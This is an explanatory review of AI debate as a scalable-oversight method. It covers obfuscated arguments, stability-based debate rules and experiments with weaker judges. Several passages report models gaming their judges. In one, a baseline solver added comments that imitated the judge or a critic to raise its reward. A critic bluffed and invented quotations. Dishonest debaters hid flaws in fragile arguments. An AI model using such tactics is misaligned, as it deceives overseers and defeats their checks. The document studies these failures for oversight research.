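The honest debater could ask the judge whether the opponent's argument is suspicious, and the debate could continue on that question. The dishonest debater can also call an honest argument suspicious. This approach might still work for RSA-2048, because Bob can explain why his proof is easier to check than Alice's. In physics, the reason for suspicion may be only that the expert has solved many problems and feels that this method makes things messy. Knowledge of that kind is hard to defend in small steps. A judge's own suspicions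 help only in familiar fields. Barnes told Filan that she might notice an odd approach to a problem in mechanics, but would have no idea what a reasonable argument looked like in quantum physics.

Another suggestion is to have both debaters start by writing out their full arguments in words the judge can understand. Each can then quote from the other's argument and point to a contradiction or an unsupported claim. The reply on behalf of the project was that this works and is close to how the team would run debates in practice. But it takes time in proportion to the length of the argument, so it can only handle problems in the complexity class MA.

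That limit may be less severe for an AI system. A machine could write out all 1,048,576 steps of Alice's argument, and Barnes and Christiano point out that a model trained to imitate a human judge could check each one. If this model wrongly rejected one in every 1,000 sound steps, it would flag about 1,050 steps, which people could review in about three hours at ten seconds each. The false step would probably be among them, unless it was a kind of mistake that both people and the model tend to miss.

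Checking every step soon becomes impractical as arguments get longer, because each level of splitting doubles the number of steps. After 60 levels there would be more than 10¹⁸. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* considers a case in which a model has learned an efficient rule of thumb from its training data, but there are about as many steps a person could judge as there are data points.

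Barnes and Christiano saw two ways forward. Researchers could look for a restricted kind of argument in which debaters reliably find flaws. Otherwise, they would need a way to trust what models learn from data without defending it again in every debate. The first option remains an open problem, and Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) lists it as an area of active research.

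Barnes and Christiano had begun to think about the second option, which they called imitative generalization. Barnes explained it to Filan with pictures of dogs. If every husky in the training pictures is standing in snow, "a husky is a dog that looks like a wolf" and "a husky is a picture with snow in it" fit the data equally well. People who know nothing about breeds can still say that the first rule is more plausible. The idea is to search for a set of written rules that people find plausible and can use to label the training pictures correctly. People then use the same rules to label new pictures. They would judge the general rules once, instead of having debaters argue over them each time. But it would take an enormous set of rules to write down what a neural network knows, and Barnes said that nobody yet had a practical way to write one that people could use.

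## Debate rules that rule out fragile arguments

Since Barnes and Christiano described obfuscated arguments, theorists have designed several sets of rules that restrict the kinds of argument that can win a debate. Each set excludes some honest arguments as well as obfuscated ones.

### Writing out the whole argument

The simplest fix is to stop splitting claims during the debate. In doubly-efficient debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced in 2023, Alice must write out her whole argument in steps that a person could judge. Bob goes through every step to find the false one, and the judge checks only the step he disputes, as in the earlier example of a million-step computation. Alice can't hide an error by splitting a claim so that nobody can tell which part is false, because every step is already in its smallest form.

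Their example is a language model that drafts contracts. Misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions of dollars, so every passage has to be right, but paying lawyers to read a whole contract for each training example would be far too expensive. Under these rules, a person reads a small, fixed number of sentences, however long the contract is. After training, the debate continues without people, and the user trusts Alice's answer unless Bob points out a flaw.

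The rules are efficient for the honest debater as well as for the judge. If a person would need *T* steps to check the answer, the honest debater needs to do work proportional to *T* log *T*, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The result also covers questions on which people's answers vary. For these, Alice predicts how likely a person is to say yes, and Bob can challenge her prediction.

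These rules make arguments much longer. Suppose an AI system's own argument has 1,000 steps, and explaining each of them to a person takes another 1,000. Alice then has to write out a million steps. If each of those also rests on an unfamiliar idea that takes 1,000 steps to explain, she has to write out a billion. A programmer working under these rules would have to write documentation that answered every objection a reviewer could plausibly raise. The original debate game was attractive because it avoided this extra work by expanding only the disputed part of the argument.

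### Putting probabilities on the pieces

Brown-Cohen and colleagues brought splitting back in 2025 with prover-estimator debate, which gives Bob an easier job. In the physics debates, the honest debater had to know which subclaim was false. In the new game, Bob only says how likely each subclaim is to be true, and Alice chooses which one to pursue. The game goes like this:

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob gives the probability that the right answer is yes. Alice earns a small reward if her answer agrees with his probability.
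2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. She then splits the question into subclaims whose answers would settle it.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how likely they are to be true or false together.
4. These probabilities imply a probability for the question Alice has just split. If it differs from the one Bob gave earlier, Alice gains points for having named the direction of his error and loses points for having named the wrong one.
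5. Alice picks a subclaim, and steps 2 to 4 repeat with it. At the bottom, a person judges the last subclaim, and Alice gains or loses points depending on how far Bob's probability was from the verdict.

The points at stake grow from round to round, so the human verdict counts most.

Suppose the right answer is no, but Alice says yes. She splits her claim into ten subclaims that must all be true. One is false, and neither debater knows which. In the old game, Bob would have had to guess, and would have been right one time in ten. Now he can say that the main claim is certainly false, that exactly one subclaim is false, and that each has a 90 per cent chance of being true. These statements agree with each other, so Alice gains nothing in step 4. She picks a subclaim and says that 90 per cent is too low. Nine times out of ten the judge finds the subclaim true and she gains 0.1 points. Otherwise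 she loses 0.9. Her average gain is

$$0.9 \times 0.1 - 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0$$

If Alice had answered no at the start, she would have earned the small reward for agreeing with Bob. Alice therefore gets less reward for lying than for telling the truth, even though nobody finds the false subclaim.

### Why the argument has to be stable

When Alice is honest, the same answers from Bob mean that she gains little. Suppose the main claim and all ten subclaims are true. A dishonest Bob can still say that the main claim is certainly false and that each subclaim has a 90 per cent chance of being true. The judge finds the chosen subclaim true, and Alice gains only 0.1 points, although Bob was completely wrong about the main claim. If the argument needed 100 subclaims, she would gain only 0.01 points.

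Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore guarantee a win for the honest Alice only if she can find a stable decomposition, one whose conclusion survives a small number of errors in its subclaims. They measure stability with a number, ρ. A decomposition is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε, however the errors are related.

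A decomposition into ten subclaims that must all be true is only 10-stable. If exactly one subclaim is wrong each time, and each is equally likely to be the wrong one, then each is wrong a tenth of the time but the conclusion is always wrong. Suppose instead that the question is whether most studies of a drug found it effective, and two thirds of them did. At least a quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn that majority, so this decomposition is 4-stable, however many studies there are.

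An early version of the paper defined stability in terms of conditional probabilities, which led to an error in the main theorem. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and corrected the error, and the July 2026 revision lists them as authors.

For a debate with *d* rounds of splitting, the corrected theorem guarantees two things:

- If Alice can answer every subclaim correctly and her decomposition is ρ-stable, honesty earns her at least 1/ρ^(d+1) points on average, no matter how powerful Bob is.
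- For any strategy Alice might use, some Bob with computing power comparable to hers can limit her average score to that same amount multiplied by the share of questions she answers correctly, plus a margin that shrinks as Bob uses more computation.

With ρ = 4 and three rounds, Alice earns at least 1/256 of a point if she is honest. If she answers only 90 per cent of the questions correctly, Bob can limit her to nine tenths of that, plus the margin. Alice therefore has a small incentive to be honest, and the number of debates needed to detect it grows in proportion to ρ^d.

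The second guarantee does not depend on stability, so Alice gains nothing by using a fragile argument when she lies. If the only arguments she can find for a true answer are fragile, the game rejects it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this the safe way to fail. They add that the game has to reject such arguments because its rules provide no way to separate the true ones from the false ones.

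The theorem also concerns averages over many questions, so the game may reward the wrong answer to a particular one. The bound on Bob's computation contains a factor of 2^(3q), where *q* is the number of subclaims in each split. This factor is about a billion for ten subclaims and more than 10⁸⁹ for 99, so Alice could not use the theorem to defend a review of 99 studies by listing them all at once.

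A less obvious limit is that the proof shows a suitable Bob of manageable size exists, but not how to find him through training. It constructs him by repeatedly correcting his probabilities until Alice can't tell them from the true answers. Each correction uses the true answers, which nobody has, so nobody can run this procedure, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues say.

### Making Alice claim more than a bare majority

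*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun, Chen and Brown-Cohen, October 2026) describes a simpler game in which Bob no longer estimates probabilities. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and says which of them are true. Bob then works out how many of her answers would have to be wrong for her conclusion to be wrong. If that number is too small, Alice loses at once. Otherwise Bob picks a subclaim at random, and the debate continues with that one. A person judges the last subclaim, and Alice wins if her answer matches the verdict.

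In their example, an AI agent has written a social science paper that relies on a statistical assumption. Everyone agrees to accept the assumption if most of the published papers on the topic are sound and support it. Alice says that two thirds of them do. If she is lying about the majority, the true share is at most a half, so at least a sixth of all the papers are ones she has described falsely. Bob picks at random from the two thirds that she says support the assumption. His chance of picking one of the false descriptions is

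$$\frac{1/6}{2/3} = \frac{1}{4}$$

He doesn't need to suspect any particular paper. If Alice is lying, she has about a 6 per cent chance of going undetected after ten picks, and about 0.3 per cent after twenty.

Now suppose Alice says that 50 of 99 papers support the assumption. A single false description would be enough to reverse the majority, and Bob might have to check all 50 papers to find it. Under these rules he doesn't have to check any, because he can object that the claim is too sensitive. The following table shows how quickly his chances improve as Alice claims a larger majority of the 99 papers:

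| Papers said to support the assumption | False descriptions needed to reverse the majority | Bob's chance of finding one per pick | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 2% | 50 |
| 55 | 6 | 11% | 9.2 |
| 60 | 11 | 18% | 5.5 |
| 66 | 17 | 26% | 3.9 |
| 75 | 26 | 35% | 2.9 |
| 99 | 50 | 51% | 2.0 |

If the rules cap sensitivity at 4, Alice needs at least 66 of the 99 papers to support the assumption. If only 60 do, she is right about the majority but can't win by counting papers.

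The last column gives what Li and colleagues call fractional block sensitivity. It measures how thinly a liar can spread false answers that together change the conclusion. To calculate it, call a set of answers a sensitive block if reversing all of them would reverse the conclusion. Give each answer *i* a weight *tᵢ* of zero or more, so that every sensitive block has a total weight of at least 1. The sensitivity is the smallest total weight that makes this possible:

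$$\rho = \min \sum_i t_i \quad \text{such that} \quad \sum_{i \in B} t_i \ge 1 \ \text{ for every sensitive block } B$$

With 66 papers out of 99, a sensitive block must include at least 17 of the 66. Each of the 66 therefore gets a weight of 1/17, for a total of 66/17, or about 3.9. Bob picks each answer with probability proportional to its weight. If Alice's conclusion is false, her false answers must form a sensitive block, so he picks one of them with probability at least 1/ρ. This ρ is also the smallest number for which the decomposition is ρ-stable, so the new game handles the same questions as prover-estimator debate.

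The saving increases when the subclaims need splitting too, for example when deciding whether a paper is sound depends on many further judgements. With *d* levels of splitting, a debate catches a lying Alice with a probability of at least 1/ρ^d. If each split has *q* = 99 subclaims and a sensitivity of 4, then for three levels:

$$\rho^d = 4^3 = 64 \qquad q^d = 99^3 = 970{,}299$$

A person who checked the whole tree would have to judge 970,299 small claims. With the new game, about 190 debates would give a 95 per cent chance of catching the lie, and each debate needs at most one human verdict. The number of debates still grows quickly with the tree's depth, d, roughly in proportion to 4^d, which is more than a million at ten levels.

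Bob does no better in the game than someone picking at random when every subclaim has to be true, because the sensitivity then equals the number of subclaims. In the formal-logic example of an obfuscated argument, each split has a sensitivity of 2, so Bob's chance of reaching the false step after 20 levels is still about one in a million. Rules that allow many levels have to set a very low limit on sensitivity, and Alice's argument would exceed that limit at the first split.

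The guarantees are stronger than those of prover-estimator debate, because they hold for every question instead of on average. Honesty is also each debater's best strategy whatever the other one does, whereas in the earlier game a good Bob had to adapt to a particular Alice. Bob needs to understand how Alice's argument fits together, but not which parts are true.

The proof assumes that the judge's verdicts are always right, and this matters more when one question takes many debates. If a judge wrongly rejected one sound claim in 100, an honest Alice would lose at least one of 190 debates about 85 per cent of the time. A single loss before a real judge therefore couldn't prove that Alice had lied.

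### Why no other rules can do much better

Li and colleagues also prove a lower bound, which limits how far anyone could improve on their game. The bound applies even to a checker who sees the whole argument tree, has an honest Bob to help, and can question Alice for as long as they like. If every split has a sensitivity of at least ρ and all the smallest claims are different, there is always some set of human verdicts whose reversal would reverse the conclusion. A checker who looks up *m* verdicts has at most an *m*/ρ^d chance of looking at any verdict in that set.

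With three levels and a sensitivity of 4, a checker needs at least 58 verdicts to be right 95 per cent of the time. The 190 debates are within a small factor of this bound. The bound also counts verdicts that Bob predicts instead of asking a person, so predicting them doesn't reduce the number he needs.

All this depends on treating human judgement as a black box. The checker can only learn what a person would say about a claim by asking, and one verdict gives no information about any other verdict. The proofs that let a single untrusted prover convince a checker of anything in PSPACE don't have this limit, but Li and colleagues think it implausible that anyone could adapt them to human judgement. They suggest looking for a weaker assumption about how people judge.

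Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) give an example of such an assumption in *How to Avoid Debate*. If the verdicts follow a low-degree polynomial, a formula simple enough that a few values determine the rest, a checker can verify a long computation with a single verdict. This requires no stability, but the guarantee holds only against a prover with limited computing power. Human judgement may well lack this structure. The result shows how much depends on treating judgement as a black box, and how useful it could be to learn something about how people's judgements relate to one another.

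Chen and colleagues also show that stable arguments can be checked without a debate. If the conclusion holds even when a small share of the answers are wrong, one system can prove its claim to a checker who looks at only a few of the answers. This removes the need for two evenly matched debaters, one of whom tells the truth.

### Whether real arguments are stable

None of the theorems shows how many of the questions people care about have stable decompositions. Both debate papers argue that the requirement is natural because human judgements are imprecise, so people should distrust a conclusion that would change if just one of many judgements were wrong. This argument is persuasive for questions such as whether a drug works, where many studies bear on the same point.

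The assumption that a result survives a few wrong answers is less persuasive for the contract that Brown-Cohen and colleagues used to introduce doubly-efficient debate. Every passage in that contract had to be right, and one comma could cost millions. The sensitivity of that question equals the number of passages, so a game that relies on stability offers no saving. Chen and colleagues open their paper with the same contract before making this assumption.

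One suggestion is that people can make many tasks more stable by rewording a question or by asking several people and taking the majority answer. This helps with careless judges but not with an argument that has one decisive step. Suppose ten people judge each of the 100 steps of a proof, and one step is false. Only ten of the 1,000 judgements are about the false step, so someone who picks one judgement at random still has a 1 per cent chance of finding it.

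Experiments so far have not tested this question. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) tests a method that relies on the same kind of robustness, using pictures of handwritten digits. The computation was a majority vote over small random samples of each picture's pixels, and the researchers used only 50 pictures, chosen because the vote on them was not close. They note that their results don't show that other pictures or harder tasks would be robust. The checker could also have estimated the result of a majority vote like this by sampling, without help from an AI system.

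Brown-Cohen and colleagues hope that the important questions fall into two groups. A computer could check proofs of claims that depend on every step, as in mathematics, and debate could handle claims that rest on a lot of uncertain evidence. The physics puzzles don't fit either group well. The honest arguments were in ordinary language, so a computer couldn't check them, and a mistake in any one of their many claims could make the whole argument fail.

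Beth Barnes raised this objection when the paper on prover-estimator debate came out. She was impressed by the technical work but thought it should not substantially change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that split up questions. She also found the title, *Avoiding Obfuscation*, a little misleading. The 2026 revision keeps the title, although the claim in its abstract is only to mitigate the problem.

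Jacob Pfau, who has worked on debate with Irving, replied in the paper's defense. He asked whether Barnes had already understood that obfuscation threatens an honest debater's ability to win but not to stop a liar. Even if she had, he argued, the paper should be significant news to most people who knew about the problem. He also asked whether she thought the Bob in the proof would need too much computation to use in practice.

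Barnes answered that she had always seen the problem as how to tell some honest arguments from obfuscated ones. She had never denied that a judge could stay safe by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. She thought the new game did not solve the examples she and Christiano had originally given.

Barnes seems to be right about those examples, since the game rejects fragile arguments whether they are honest or not. Pfau's point matters more for safety. Before this work, a dishonest debater with a well-made obfuscated argument could win, and a model could learn that lying is rewarded. The new rules remove that reward in theory, but they don't let people use the honest arguments that the physics debaters had.

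Barnes saw two other reasons for hope. Obfuscated arguments might seldom come up in practice, or researchers might design rules that distinguish cases where the debaters can quickly tell which subclaims are true. In the RSA-2048 example, the debaters can do this for lemmas about the primality test, but not for claims about where the factors are. Rules that made this distinction would make some long and fragile honest arguments usable again.

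Pfau proposed a way to measure how often people can find stable arguments. The debaters read a textbook proof that the judge can't see and argue about whether it uses a certain theorem. A dishonest debater can present a different but correct proof, so checking its steps would not show whether the textbook's proof uses the theorem. The honest debater has to explain why a textbook author would have chosen one proof over the other. Pfau pointed out that it isn't clear what independent pieces of evidence for that would look like.

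### Training models to play these games

Even when a stable argument exists, a model has to learn to find it, so Lechner and colleagues argue that the theory should centre on learning. They measure success by how many questions the debaters get wrong while working out the judge's standard.

One example shows how a goal that seems reasonable can stop the debaters from learning. The debate is about a single question with two possible answers. Alice gives an answer and one of two arguments. The judge always reaches the truth if she uses the good argument, but accepts whatever Bob says if she uses the bad one. Alice keeps using the same answer and argument until she loses.

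Suppose Bob always agrees with Alice. There is a one in four chance that she starts with the wrong answer and the bad argument, in which case she wins every round and never learns the truth. If Bob always contradicts her, she makes at most 1.5 mistakes on average. But if Bob wants to minimize his worst-case losses, agreeing is as good as any other strategy, because he might face a perfect Alice and lose every round anyway. Lechner and colleagues recommend counting only the losses that Bob could have avoided.

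Without this change, a Bob trained to win would probably learn to contradict her. Even with the better goal, opposing debaters sometimes fail to learn where cooperating debaters succeed. In one such case, cooperating debaters make at most one mistake, while opposing debaters can get half of all the questions wrong. The authors conclude that training cooperating systems deserves more attention, but they don't show how to stop such systems from working together to deceive the judge, which an opponent is meant to prevent.

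The game by Li and colleagues avoids part of this difficulty. Bob calculates the weights and picks a subclaim at random, so only Alice has to learn. In prover-estimator debate, both sides have to learn, and *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) tested whether language models could do so.

The questions came from QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice reading tests on passages of several thousand words. Alice and Bob started as two copies of Llama 3.2 with a billion parameters, a very small model by current standards. Alice defended an answer by splitting it into subclaims, Bob gave them probabilities, and Alice chose where to continue. At the end, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 2.0 judged the last subclaim several times, and the majority vote became the verdict. Training lasted for up to 100 cycles, with three debates per question. Bob learned in every cycle to bring his probabilities closer to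 the verdicts. Reinforcement learning updated Alice only in every fifth cycle because, under the theory, Bob must adapt to her before she changes again.

Neither Alice nor Bob improved much. Bob's accuracy stayed at around 0.6, and his probabilities were erratic. Alice's average reward was mostly negative, and she behaved almost the same as the original model. Versions with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters did no better, although the largest took four days to train for 120 cycles. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter version, Alice's subclaims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support. Bob's probabilities were close to 50 per cent at every level, even though he could see the whole passage.

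Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between the incentives in the theory and the way language models learn. They deny that model size alone explains the failure, but they also list it as a limitation of their experiment. The results can't separate the effect of size from the effect of the mismatch. Alice was updated once every five cycles, which gave her at most 20 chances to learn in the main experiment, so it isn't surprising that she hardly changed. The verdicts she learned from were noisy and only weakly related to whether her answers were correct. A larger model with more training might do better, or it might fail for the reason Guan and Hou give.

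The experiment also provides little evidence about obfuscated arguments, because the debates were short and Guan and Hou included no arguments with a deliberately hidden flaw. They say their results don't refute prover-estimator debate, and they propose building up to a proper test in stages. Researchers would first make sure that the final verdicts were reliable, then teach Bob to give accurate probabilities before he faced an opponent who was also learning. They would try long arguments with hidden errors only after both sides could learn the ordinary game.

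## Debates judged by someone who knows less

In Guan and Hou's experiment, the judges were far more capable than the debaters. Debate is meant for the opposite situation, and in most other experiments the judge was a person or model that knew less than the debaters.

A judge can know less than the debaters for two reasons. With an information gap, the judge hasn't seen material the debaters have. Someone who hasn't read a detective novel can't name the murderer, but would understand the page that reveals who it is. With an ability gap, the judge has all the material and still can't work out the answer, like an inexperienced programmer with a thousand lines of faulty code. Debaters facing an information gap only have to find the right page and show it to the judge, so only an ability gap tests whether debate can turn a hard idea into something the judge can check.

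### Judges who had not read the text

The image test by Irving and colleagues created an information gap by showing the classifier only six pixels of each handwritten digit. Researchers then turned to stories, with questions from QuALITY, the collection of reading tests that Guan and Hou used later. Parrish and colleagues had people argue for rival answers, first in one turn and then in two, but neither version helped judges answer the questions (*Single-turn debate does not help humans answer hard reading-comprehension questions* and *Two-turn debate doesn't help humans answer hard reading comprehension questions*, both 2022).

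Michael and colleagues had more success in 2023, using skilled human debaters who had read the story and judges who hadn't. These judges were more accurate than judges in consultancies, where a single adviser argues for an assigned answer and replies to the judge's questions. The advantage disappeared when GPT-4 debated instead. In 2024, Khan and colleagues got debate to work with language models, and judges became more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive.

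Longer debates and better debaters probably explain part of the change since 2022. The comparison with consultancy also favours debate, because a consultancy's adviser has to defend the wrong answer half the time. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), many of the judges' errors in human consultancies happened because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence.

A few quotations can settle a question about a story because the answer often depends on something stated outright in the text, which anyone who can read will recognise. In Ought's test, two quotations misled judges into thinking that a film was about high-school activists. A third quotation mentioning that a character had graduated from college would probably have corrected them. An opponent has a reason to look for that quotation, while a lone adviser defending the false claim has a reason to leave it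 out.

If this explanation is right, judges should do almost as well with two advisers who never answer each other, as long as each brings evidence for a different answer. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) tested this with model judges in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. The judges were right 77 per cent of the time with two separate advisers, close to the figure for debate. Either the debaters weren't really refuting each other, or the refutations didn't help the judge. Training the debaters to win raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points, but training advisers to persuade had no such effect.

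In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind led by Zachary Kenton tested debate on problems in mathematics, code and logic, with weaker models as judges and no information hidden from them. Debate's advantage over consultancy was smaller than when texts were hidden from the judge, and debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly.

### Judges who can see everything

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, asked when debate helps a judge that is weaker than the debaters. A model called the proposer wrote a solution to a problem. A second copy of the model, the critic, said whether it agreed and why, and both could then reply. A weaker model read the problem and the whole exchange and decided whether the solution was correct. They compared this with a form of consultancy, in which the proposer argued for its own solution with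 no critic. This comparison is fairer than the earlier ones because the proposer never had to defend an assigned answer.

*When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), a later account by the same researchers, adds problems in mathematics. They measure judges by macro-F1, which averages how well a judge recognises correct solutions and how well it recognises wrong ones. If a proposer is right 60.8 per cent of the time, a judge that approves everything has an accuracy of 60.8 per cent but a macro-F1 of only 37.8 out of 100. The results were:

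| Task | Proposer and critic | Judge | Solution only | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 71.9 | 76.6 | 90.6 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.1 | 61.5 | 77.3 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 64.1 | 53.5 | 69.0 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 75.0 | 68.2 | 74.6 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 62.5 | 54.1 | 57.5 |
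| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 66.1 | 69.2 | 83.3 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 78.9 | 77.7 | 79.1 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 72.9 | 74.1 | 73.9 |

Elasky and colleagues count five of these eight rows as successes. In those five, judges' plain accuracy was 2.5 to 10.9 percentage points higher with debate than with consultancy, mostly because they approved fewer wrong solutions.

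The mathematics results are weaker than this count suggests. In all three mathematics rows, the judge did worse after hearing the proposer argue than after just reading the solution. With debate, gpt-oss only did as well as it had from reading the solution, and Qwen3-4B, the smallest judge, still did worse.

The researchers conclude that debate helps only when the judge is above a minimum level of ability. That ability seems to be checking answers. It can't be solving the problems, because Gemini 3 Flash solved only 12.5 per cent of the logic puzzles by itself but gained a great deal from debate, while gpt-oss-20B solved 59 per cent of the programming problems and gained almost nothing. In the logic puzzles, from a set called ARC-AGI-2, the solver uses pairs of coloured grids to infer the rule that turns one into the other, then applies it to a new grid. A judge that can't find the rule may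 still be able to confirm that a proposed rule gets one square wrong, once the critic points to the square.

Judges that gained nothing from a critic tended to stop checking solutions themselves when they had one. Elasky and colleagues reviewed a sample of correct verdicts for signs that the judge had worked anything out for itself. On code, gpt-oss-20B had done so in 67 to 82 per cent of the verdicts without a critic but in only 16 to 31 per cent with one. It summarised the critic's opinion instead of testing it. These critics were no better than their judges at telling right solutions from wrong ones, so the judges had little to gain from them.

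Weak judges may do better with debaters who cooperate. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) tested a format in which two models settle their disagreement step by step. It raised the weakest judge's accuracy by 6.3 per cent on average compared with debate, but two stronger judges did slightly worse with it. The paper suggests that a weak judge can verify an agreed result more easily than it can choose between two sophisticated opponents. The format is useful only if the models haven't agreed on something false.

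Even the judges that benefited may have been trusting the critic more than checking it. On code, Qwen3.5-35B's recall, a measure of how many cases it judged correctly, was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Some of the drop arises because critics tend to be wrong on harder problems, but Elasky and colleagues think the judge was probably "just rubber stamping". The critics could also agree with the proposer and had no instruction to mislead. Julian Michael, who led the 2023 reading experiments, objected that this was a more elaborate way of grading answers rather than adversarial debate, which is the case that matters for oversight.

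No one split up the problems either. The critic's opening statement accounted for nearly all the gain, and removing every later reply changed only 1 to 6 per cent of verdicts in the successful pairs on code and logic. The experiments therefore show that one good objection can help a weaker judge, but they don't test whether a series of smaller and smaller disputes can also help.

### Picking the solutions that win debates

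The solutions in these experiments came from models that had not been trained to win the judge's approval. A model trained on the judge's verdicts may learn which mistakes the judge overlooks. Arcadia Alignment, an AI safety research group, imitated the effect of such training without training a model.

For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals of each critique. Each question therefore required more than 52,000 texts and cost about $500. A weaker model, usually Qwen3.6-35B, judged each exchange by answering only "yes" or "no". The solution's score was the judge's probability of answering "yes".

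They then calculated what would happen if the proposer drew *n* solutions at random and kept the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-N. For a solution ranked *r*th from the bottom out of *N*, the chance of being kept is

$$\left(\frac{r}{N}\right)^n - \left(\frac{r-1}{N}\right)^n$$

With 50 solutions and *n* = 10, the proposer keeps the judge's favourite about 18 per cent of the time and one of its top five about 65 per cent of the time. A larger *n* imitates more training. The same calculation works for the critic, which keeps the critique that lowers the score most. If both sides selected as hard as possible, the winner would be the solution *a* that survives its most damaging critique *c*:

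$$\max_a \min_c J(a, c)$$

Here *J* is the judge's score after reading both.

On ten programming questions, choosing solutions by the judge's score alone raised the scores but lowered the share of correct programs. This stopped when the judge also read a critique, and adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further. On the coloured-grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, which are easier than those of ARC-AGI-2, selection by the judge alone raised accuracy by about 20 points, and a rebuttal again helped. On proofs written for a computer to check, a critique helped but a rebuttal made results worse, and letting the proposer think for longer worked better than either.

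The most damaging of ten critiques was only about as useful as a typical one. This fits poorly with the theory that debate works because the opponent searches hard for the flaw. But Arcadia Alignment calls the result inconclusive. The main experiments used only 28 questions, and the estimates become noisier as selection gets stricter. The questions may also have been too easy for a better critic to make a difference.

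Two of the published critiques suggest another reason to be cautious. Both criticise a program that uses a wrong formula to calculate the average number of random steps needed to visit every point of a network. Both critics test it on a central point with two neighbours, for which the program gives 6. One critic also calculates 6 and concludes that the program is right by accident, and the judge then gives the program a 59 per cent chance of being correct. The other calculates 4 and presents this as a counterexample, and the judge's estimate falls to zero.

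The true answer is 5. The first step always reaches one neighbour. After that, each attempt to reach the other takes two steps, back to the centre and out again, and succeeds half the time, so reaching it takes four more steps on average. Arcadia Alignment presents the second critique as a success, and the formula does fail on this network. But the critic got the decisive calculation wrong, and the judge believed the critic anyway. A judge that has to answer in one word has little chance to redo the calculation. When the group let the judge reason first, solutions chosen by the judge alone became more accurate, but the other results barely changed.

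On another programming question, even the strongest critic had no counterexample. It named the search method that could fail and worked through an example, but the program gave the right result, so the critic could add only that a more complicated case might break it. The honest physics debaters had a similar problem when they knew that an argument was wrong but couldn't show where. The researchers had also switched off the models' private reasoning to save money, so critics often made several false accusations before finding a real flaw, and by then the judge had grown suspicious.

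The debates in this study ended after a critique and a rebuttal. Arcadia Alignment next wants to study rules that reward splitting a problem into simpler subclaims.

### Training against a judge that can be fooled

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), which Google DeepMind published in August, describes training models on competition mathematics with reinforcement learning. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a model supplies the rewards. Reward hacking means earning those rewards by exploiting the judge's mistakes. Alice, a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, solved a problem, and Bob, the same model in another role, wrote a short critique. The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite then voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was correct. Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favor, and Bob's was the remaining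 share.

In the baseline, the judge saw only Alice's solution. A third version rewarded Alice for matching the known right answers, to show how well training could go with perfect supervision. The highest accuracy on new problems was 72.6 per cent in the baseline, 74.7 per cent with debate and 77.3 per cent when Alice was trained on the known answers. Debate therefore closed about 45 per cent of the gap between the baseline and perfect supervision.

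Kenton and colleagues consider what happened after the peak more important than the two extra points. In the baseline, Alice's accuracy fell while her rewards kept rising, but with debate her accuracy stayed near its peak. Debate is meant for situations where the right answers are unknown and nobody can tell when to stop training, so a method that keeps accuracy from falling is valuable.

The baseline Alice found crude tricks, such as adding comments to her solutions that imitated the judge or a critic. She did this in about 90 per cent of cases 30 per cent of the way through training, and in nearly all of them by 60 per cent. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500. Debate prevented most of this, although Alice still skipped steps and occasionally declared a problem faulty.

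Bob learned tricks too. He pointed out real gaps, but he also quibbled over the wording of problems and used bold type and capital letters. In one version, he was instructed to confirm correct solutions, but he learned during training to attack them anyway because he was rewarded only when Alice lost. In early tests with no length limit on critiques, Bob won almost every debate and accuracy collapsed. The researchers therefore limited him to between 50 and 150 words, which may also stop him from explaining a subtle error. They believe that without such restrictions, debate training will probably produce a critic that exploits the judge by default.

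They also tried a weaker judge, which could not reason privately and had to give its verdict in fewer than 50 words. Accuracy held up better with a critique than without one, and better still when Alice could reply. Bob now bluffed constantly and invented quotations from Alice's solution, and Alice answered in capital letters. Alice's reply nearly made up for the weaker judge, but a person would not want to rely on either side's arguments.

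In a follow-up post with the same title, Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain that this matters less than it seems, because developers would use only Alice's first answer after training. It is acceptable for Bob to lie as long as his attacks teach Alice to give correct answers. If the method works, users get a better answer but no breakdown they can check.

In a smaller test of breaking solutions into steps, Kenton and colleagues told Alice to write short numbered steps and left out the critic. Accuracy peaked below the baseline and then fell quickly. They suspect that the format took effort away from the mathematics. Dividing the text into small pieces was not enough to help this judge, but numbered steps can't necessarily be judged on their own, so the test provides little evidence about better ways of splitting a solution.

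The gap between Alice and the judge was also modest. The judge could solve 66.7 per cent of the new problems by itself, and Alice began slightly below that. The judge ruled only on the final answer, so if it found a flaw in Alice's reasoning, it might still have to solve the problem to find out whether she had reached the right answer by luck. This makes judging harder than checking one disputed step.

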